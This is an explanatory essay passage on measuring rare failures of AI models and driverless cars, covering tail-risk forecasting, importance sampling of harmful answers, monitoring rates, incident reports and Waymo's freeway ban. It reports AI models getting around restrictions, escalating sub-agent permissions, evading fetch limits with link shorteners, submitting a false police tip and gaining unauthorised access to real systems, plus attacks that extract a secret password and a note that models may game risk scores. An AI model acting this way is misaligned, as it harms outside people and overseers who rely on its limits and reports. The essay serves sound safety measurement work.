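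The third is a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while 891 later prompts contain about three on average. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. A more flexible curve, such as the generalised Pareto distribution, doesn't help, because the data contain no sign of the missing kind.

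The forecast can also be too high on natural data. Schwarzer and Niekum examined five other sets of scores from WildChat, with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 later ones, and the average forecast was too high for four of them. Three of the four seemed to approach an upper limit that the fitted line exceeded. The direction of the error can also change with the size of the test. For the probability of an offensive first word in Qwen3-0.6B, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore cannot correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

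Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its tail follows the line. In the password task and a simple navigation game, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 60 and 14, and also lowered the worst risks. A first attempt on the real prompts broke the models, which began replying with strings of asterisks. A gentler version left Qwen3-0.6B working normally and reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements that were not used in training.

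### Sampling rare answers more efficiently

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and estimating small ones by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Checking only one answer per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes complies with. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer, but over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74%.

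To reduce the number of answers they need, the researchers use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, and sample from this unsafe version. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so an answer that the unsafe version is a thousand times more likely to give counts as a thousandth of an answer. The average of these weights, with harmless answers counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's elicitation probability. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

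That comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates. Angell and colleagues report an estimate of five in a trillion, but their benchmark of 10,000 ordinary answers gives little information about rates below roughly one in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful answers.

The estimates depend heavily on wording. For one request, the chance that Llama 3.1 8B would comply rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the most harmful of 25 paraphrases, none of which was designed as an attack. An elicitation probability for one wording therefore gives little indication of how the model will respond to the same request in other words.

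Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the riskiest unseen query, and the forecasts were close. However, this test was much easier than the earlier ones. They split 7,725 paraphrases at random and used a sample of 30% to predict the other 70%, so the unseen set was only 2.3 times the size of the sample. Nearly every request had paraphrases in both sets, so the sample was unlikely to miss a rare kind of request.

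Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without building an unsafe one. As the model generates answers, their method repeatedly shifts computation towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating the probability of rare outputs from studying what they look like, which a developer needs to know to prevent them.

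These methods can make a rare answer to a known query easier to measure, but they do not find queries missing from the test set. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study rare inputs instead, estimating how often random text leads a small model to choose a particular next word. The probabilities range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Their method splits the rare event into stages. For example, a chance of one in a million is the product of six successive chances of one in ten, each of which takes few samples to estimate.

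Parulekar and Liu compared the new method with an older one that tends to overestimate rare probabilities. When errors in both directions counted about equally, the new method did better on two of three models and nearly matched the older one on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because of its upward bias. They conclude that auditors looking for catastrophic failures may prefer the method that errs on the high side, while a developer who has to investigate every alarm may prefer the more accurate one.

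## Records of deployed systems and the cost of rare failures

A failure that occurs in one of every 100,000 uses happens about ten times a day in a service with a million daily uses. At that scale, the operator can count failures instead of forecasting them from a small test set. But someone has to notice the failures, and calculating their rate also requires knowing how many uses the count covers.

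If the failures are independent of one another, there will be between 4 and 17 on nearly every day. If they all come from one scenario, such as a file format that only one customer uses, the service may run for eleven months without a failure and then have 3,650 in the twelfth. The yearly average is the same in both cases. The customer will probably complain about the concentrated failures, while ten scattered failures a day are easy to miss among a million conversations.

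A team that reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day will find one of these scattered failures about every 100 days. An automatic detector can check every conversation, but most of its alarms will be false. If it catches all ten failures and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which ten are real.

### Rates from automatic monitoring

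*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of safety results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, lists four rates from the company's automatic monitoring, measured per completion (one response from the model).

| Behaviour | Share of completions | Per million completions |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction | below 0.01% | fewer than 100 |
| Raising a sub-agent's permissions | below 0.01% | fewer than 100 |
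| Clear dishonesty | below 0.0002% | fewer than 2 |
| Unauthorised data transfer | below 0.0002% | fewer than 2 |

An agent may need hundreds of completions for one task. If 0.01% of completions include an attempt to get around a restriction, and those attempts are spread evenly, about 2% of tasks with 200 completions would include at least one. Someone who reads the first row as a rate per task could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 200.

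The measured rates include only the cases the monitor detects, so if it detects half of them, the true rates are twice as high. The category of "clear" dishonesty also excludes dishonesty that is hard to spot.

Rates also depend on what people ask the model to do. In tests of destructive behaviour during programming work, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time when testers wrote the beginning of its output, compared with 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those tests measure how the model behaves after something has pushed it towards destructive behaviour, which may seldom happen in ordinary use.

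A deployed system's failure rate can change even when the model does not. Suppose specialists trigger a failure once in 10,000 uses and everyone else triggers it once in a million. If specialists grow from 10% to 20% of the traffic, the overall rate rises from about 11 to about 21 per million. The rate may later fall because people who ran into the failure have stopped asking that kind of question, and an operator could mistake this for an improvement in the model.

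### Anthropic's incident reports

In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, the company described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites and servers in ways nobody intended. It sorted them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
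- working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The four kinds differ greatly in severity, so a single total would count a shortened link the same as a command run on someone else's server.

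According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this on October 7, when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in their records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

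A spam filter stopped the false tip from doing damage, and for 81 days the people who received the tip did not know that an AI model had sent it. Anyone counting AI incidents from police reports during that time would have found none.

Anthropic presents these cases as examples it observed during evaluations and internal use. They show that a behaviour can happen, and sometimes how, but not how often. One false tip could come from a thousand visited pages or from ten million, and only some of those pages had a form that could do harm. A rate from such exercises also might not hold for customers, who rarely ask a model to invent tasks for random websites.

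Even when the number of records is known, it can be the wrong denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of model runs. In August it found the fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, and then searched a broader selection of about 481 million. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower.

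Neither figure measures how readily the models break into systems. All four incidents happened in evaluations from the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The most informative rate would divide the incidents by the number of runs with that error, since Claude had no comparable opportunity in the other transcripts.

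The wider search had two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is only partly reassuring, because finding four out of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a search that misses about half of such incidents. A Claude model reviewing a transcript may also overlook the same things that another Claude model overlooked when it acted.

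Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Because the total number of runs is known, we can calculate a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 36%.

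The 21% applies to that exercise under those conditions. Anthropic considers the misbehaviour in the four earlier incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible, but a test made up only of cyberattack exercises cannot confirm it.

Counts from different companies are harder still to compare. Fortune notes that in September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour. Six reports from OpenAI and four kinds of action from Anthropic do not show whose models behave better, because a company that searches more and publishes more appears to have more incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that Anthropic's October disclosure led the US government to impose a reporting requirement. Such a rule can limit a company's freedom to keep known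 incidents private, but companies cannot report failures that nobody has noticed.

### Waymo's average and the freeway closures

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a much better record of total use against which to count failures. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Yet on November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways.

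KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the DMV judged driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. The DMV said that three cars had driven into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this incident to November 5. Another car had apparently tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents on May 18 had already led to restrictions and repairs. The order will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

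Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five of Waymo's 13 operating areas where the cars had been using freeways. Only two of these, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, are in California. The cars continued to drive on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

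These accounts are consistent. The 82% covers only crashes that injured someone, so a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone does not affect it. The DMV was concerned about what could happen to the workers next time.

The average could also hide a dangerous scenario if crashes had occurred in it. In a hypothetical example, human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same miles, one of them in a construction zone, and Waymo's cars had 18, five of them in construction zones. Waymo would then be five times as dangerous as human drivers in construction zones and 87% safer everywhere else, but still 82% safer overall. Waymo reports no such crashes in the November incidents.

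Three cars in one closure are closer to one failure than to three, since they ran similar software and met the same signs and barriers. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many closures Waymo's cars had handled correctly. The DMV did not need that number to act, because its strongest evidence was that the cars had done the same thing in May and that the repairs had not prevented a repeat.

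### Failures over many steps

The common argument that long tasks amplify small error rates assumes that every step carries the same independent risk. Under that assumption, if an agent fails at 0.5% of steps and any failed step ruins the task, its chance of completing 50 steps is $0.995^{50}$, or 78%. If instead 0.5% of tasks fail at every step and the others never fail, the average failure rate per step is still 0.5%, but 99.5% of tasks succeed.

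For an average failure rate $q$ per step and a task of $n$ steps, the share of tasks without any failed step must satisfy

$$1-nq\le P(\text{success})\le 1-q,$$

where zero replaces the lower limit if $nq$ exceeds 1. The lower limit applies when no task has more than one failed step, which spreads the failures over as many tasks as possible. With 50 steps and a rate of 0.5%, success can therefore lie anywhere from 75% to 99.5%. The independent calculation gives a result close to the worst possible one.

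The table shows three ways of distributing the same average risk of 0.5% per step. In the middle column, one task in ten has a 5% risk at each step and the other nine have none.

| Steps | Same risk in every task | Risk in one task in ten | Certain failure in 0.5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.1% | 96.0% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 77.8% | 90.8% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 36.7% | 90.0% | 99.5% |

The column that applies depends on how long the cause of the failure lasts. A system prompt usually stays the same throughout a task. If a model fails only under certain system prompts, a task is either at risk of failure from its first step or not at risk at all, as in the last column.

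When prompts or tools change during a task, each change adds another chance that the agent will get one it cannot handle. The success rate then depends on the number of separate conditions, which can be much smaller than the number of steps. If a 50-step task uses five tools for ten steps each, and there is an independent 0.5% chance for each tool that the agent cannot handle it, the task succeeds $0.995^5$, or 97.5%, of the time. If the agent used a new tool or document at every step, each with the same 0.5% risk, the success rate would fall to 78%.

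When the prompt changes within a task, the success rate can also be far lower than it would be if failures were independent. Suppose every task is the same chain of ten steps, each with its own prompt, and the model always fails under one prompt and always succeeds under the other nine. The average success rate per step is 90%, and if failures were independent at that rate, about 35% of tasks would succeed. Instead, no task succeeds, because every task includes the prompt that always fails.

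Real agents also recover from some mistakes, as GPT-4o sometimes did in ComtradeBench after asking for the nonexistent page 0. Other mistakes make later steps more likely to fail. If the agent continues after an error, an operator can check the logs to see whether failed steps are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few. With 250 failed steps across 1,000 tasks of 50 steps each, independent failures would affect about 222 tasks, while fully concentrated failures would affect only five.

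### Repairs, retries, routing and minimum scores

The best response to a rare failure depends on the same pattern. The next table shows the share of 50-step tasks that succeed under the two extreme assumptions. Except where noted, the operator detects every failure.

| Response | Independent failures at 0.5% of steps | Certain failure in 0.5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 99.5% |
| Retry each failed step once | 99.9% | 99.5% |
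| The same, but a fifth of failures go unnoticed | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Give failed tasks to an equally good second model with unrelated failures | 95.1% | over 99.9% |
| Recognise the bad tasks and decline them | 77.8% | 100% of accepted tasks |

Retrying works best against random failures, which also do the most damage over long tasks. It does not help when the scenario itself causes the failure. Random failures also have to be detected before they can be retried, so if a fifth of them go unnoticed, about 5% of tasks still fail. A retry can also cause harm if the first attempt had already taken effect, for example by paying a refund a second time.

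When a model tries to break a rule and fails, a retry gives it another chance to succeed. If a detector catches 90% of attempts, a model that tries five times has a 41% chance of getting past it at least once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter arrangement, in which a classifier detects models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

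Avoiding or repairing a known bad scenario is usually the easiest remedy. Dropping templates 04 and 07 raises Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's average on MMLU-Pro from 68.6 to 73.75. California's order similarly excludes freeways but still allows city streets. Repair is less certain than avoidance, as the return of Waymo's construction-zone problem shows, so a repaired system needs to be tested again in the scenario where it failed.

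If users cannot avoid the scenario, the operator can route it to another model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81 on MMLU-Pro under both of the templates on which Flash-Lite's score collapsed. Sending those two templates to Pro and the other eight to the cheaper Flash-Lite would raise the lowest of the ten scores from 45 to 71 and the mean to 75.2. Routing works here because the operator knows the template before the model starts. It is much harder when the trigger is an unusual phrase in a user's question.

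Routing also assumes that the second model does not share the weakness. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, warn about faults in the platforms on which banks build many agents. A compromised tool or overly broad access rights would affect every agent on the platform. Switching between those agents would not help, and testing each agent separately might not reveal the common cause.

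Hsu and colleagues propose a document for each deployed agent that states what it may do, under which conditions and with which minimum levels of performance. An agent that fails a safety minimum gets no approval, however good its average. The approval covers only one configuration, so a new model, an added tool or wider access rights can cancel it or require further tests. Their paper is a working draft, and they offer the scheme as a way to make claims testable. The scheme suits a user worried about collapses better than *CreditAudit*'s rule of choosing a low-fluctuation tier first, because a minimum applies directly to the bad result.

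Minimum scores need enough data to be reliable, however. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 75% in every scenario, and a tester requires at least 65% on 100 questions in each. The model will score below 65% by chance about 1% of the time in any one scenario. With ten scenarios, the tester wrongly rejects the model 9% of the time, and with 100 scenarios, 61%. Retesting each failed scenario with new questions would prevent most of these false rejections. Without retests, a model tested in more scenarios is more likely to be wrongly rejected.

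### Choosing a model that sometimes fails badly

A model with a higher average and rare failures is often the better choice. If it drafts text that an editor reads anyway, or writes code that has to pass reliable tests, a bad result wastes a few minutes and the other results are better on average. The model is also the better choice if its worst score is above the alternative's best, as with Flash-Lite and Qwen3-32B.

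When the losses are financial and the operator can absorb them, the comparison is simple. Let the model with the higher average be worth $g$ more per use, and let it fail with probability $\varepsilon$ at a cost of $L$, while the steadier model has no such failures. The first model is better on average if

$$g>\varepsilon L.$$

A system with an advantage of 10 cents per use and one failure in 100,000 uses is the better choice as long as a failure costs less than 10,000 dollars.

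The operator rarely knows $\varepsilon$ this well. If a model never fails in 10,000 test uses, its failure rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the model is worth choosing only if a failure costs less than about 330 dollars. A cautious buyer might reject a model that never failed in testing because the test was too short for the amount at stake. The steadier model needs an equally long test, since it may have rare failures too.

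Averages are a poor guide when a single failure can be ruinous. Suppose a company uses a model 1,000 times a day, and one use in 100,000 causes a loss that bankrupts it. The company has only about a 3% chance of surviving the year, and if it goes bankrupt, it never collects the later gains included in the average. Weighing average gains against losses is also morally unsound when the harm falls on someone who receives none of the benefit. Saving ten cents on each of a million conversations does not make up for a death or for the permanent loss of a stranger's medical records.

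When failures can cause irreversible harm, the model with rare failures should therefore be rejected if there is a safer way to do the work. But a non-zero risk is not enough to reject a system, because people cause irreversible harm too. Based on Waymo's figures, banning its cars from all roads would probably have led to more injuries if comparable human drivers had made the same trips instead. California's order is narrower, so it should be assessed by comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers on freeways with construction work.

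An operator can often keep the stronger model but not let it take irreversible actions on its own. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, an agent for loan applications collects the credit history, verifies the applicant's income and fills in the form, but waits for a person's approval each time before it writes to the bank's systems. If the logs show that people approve every request by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would treat the bank's claim of human control as false.
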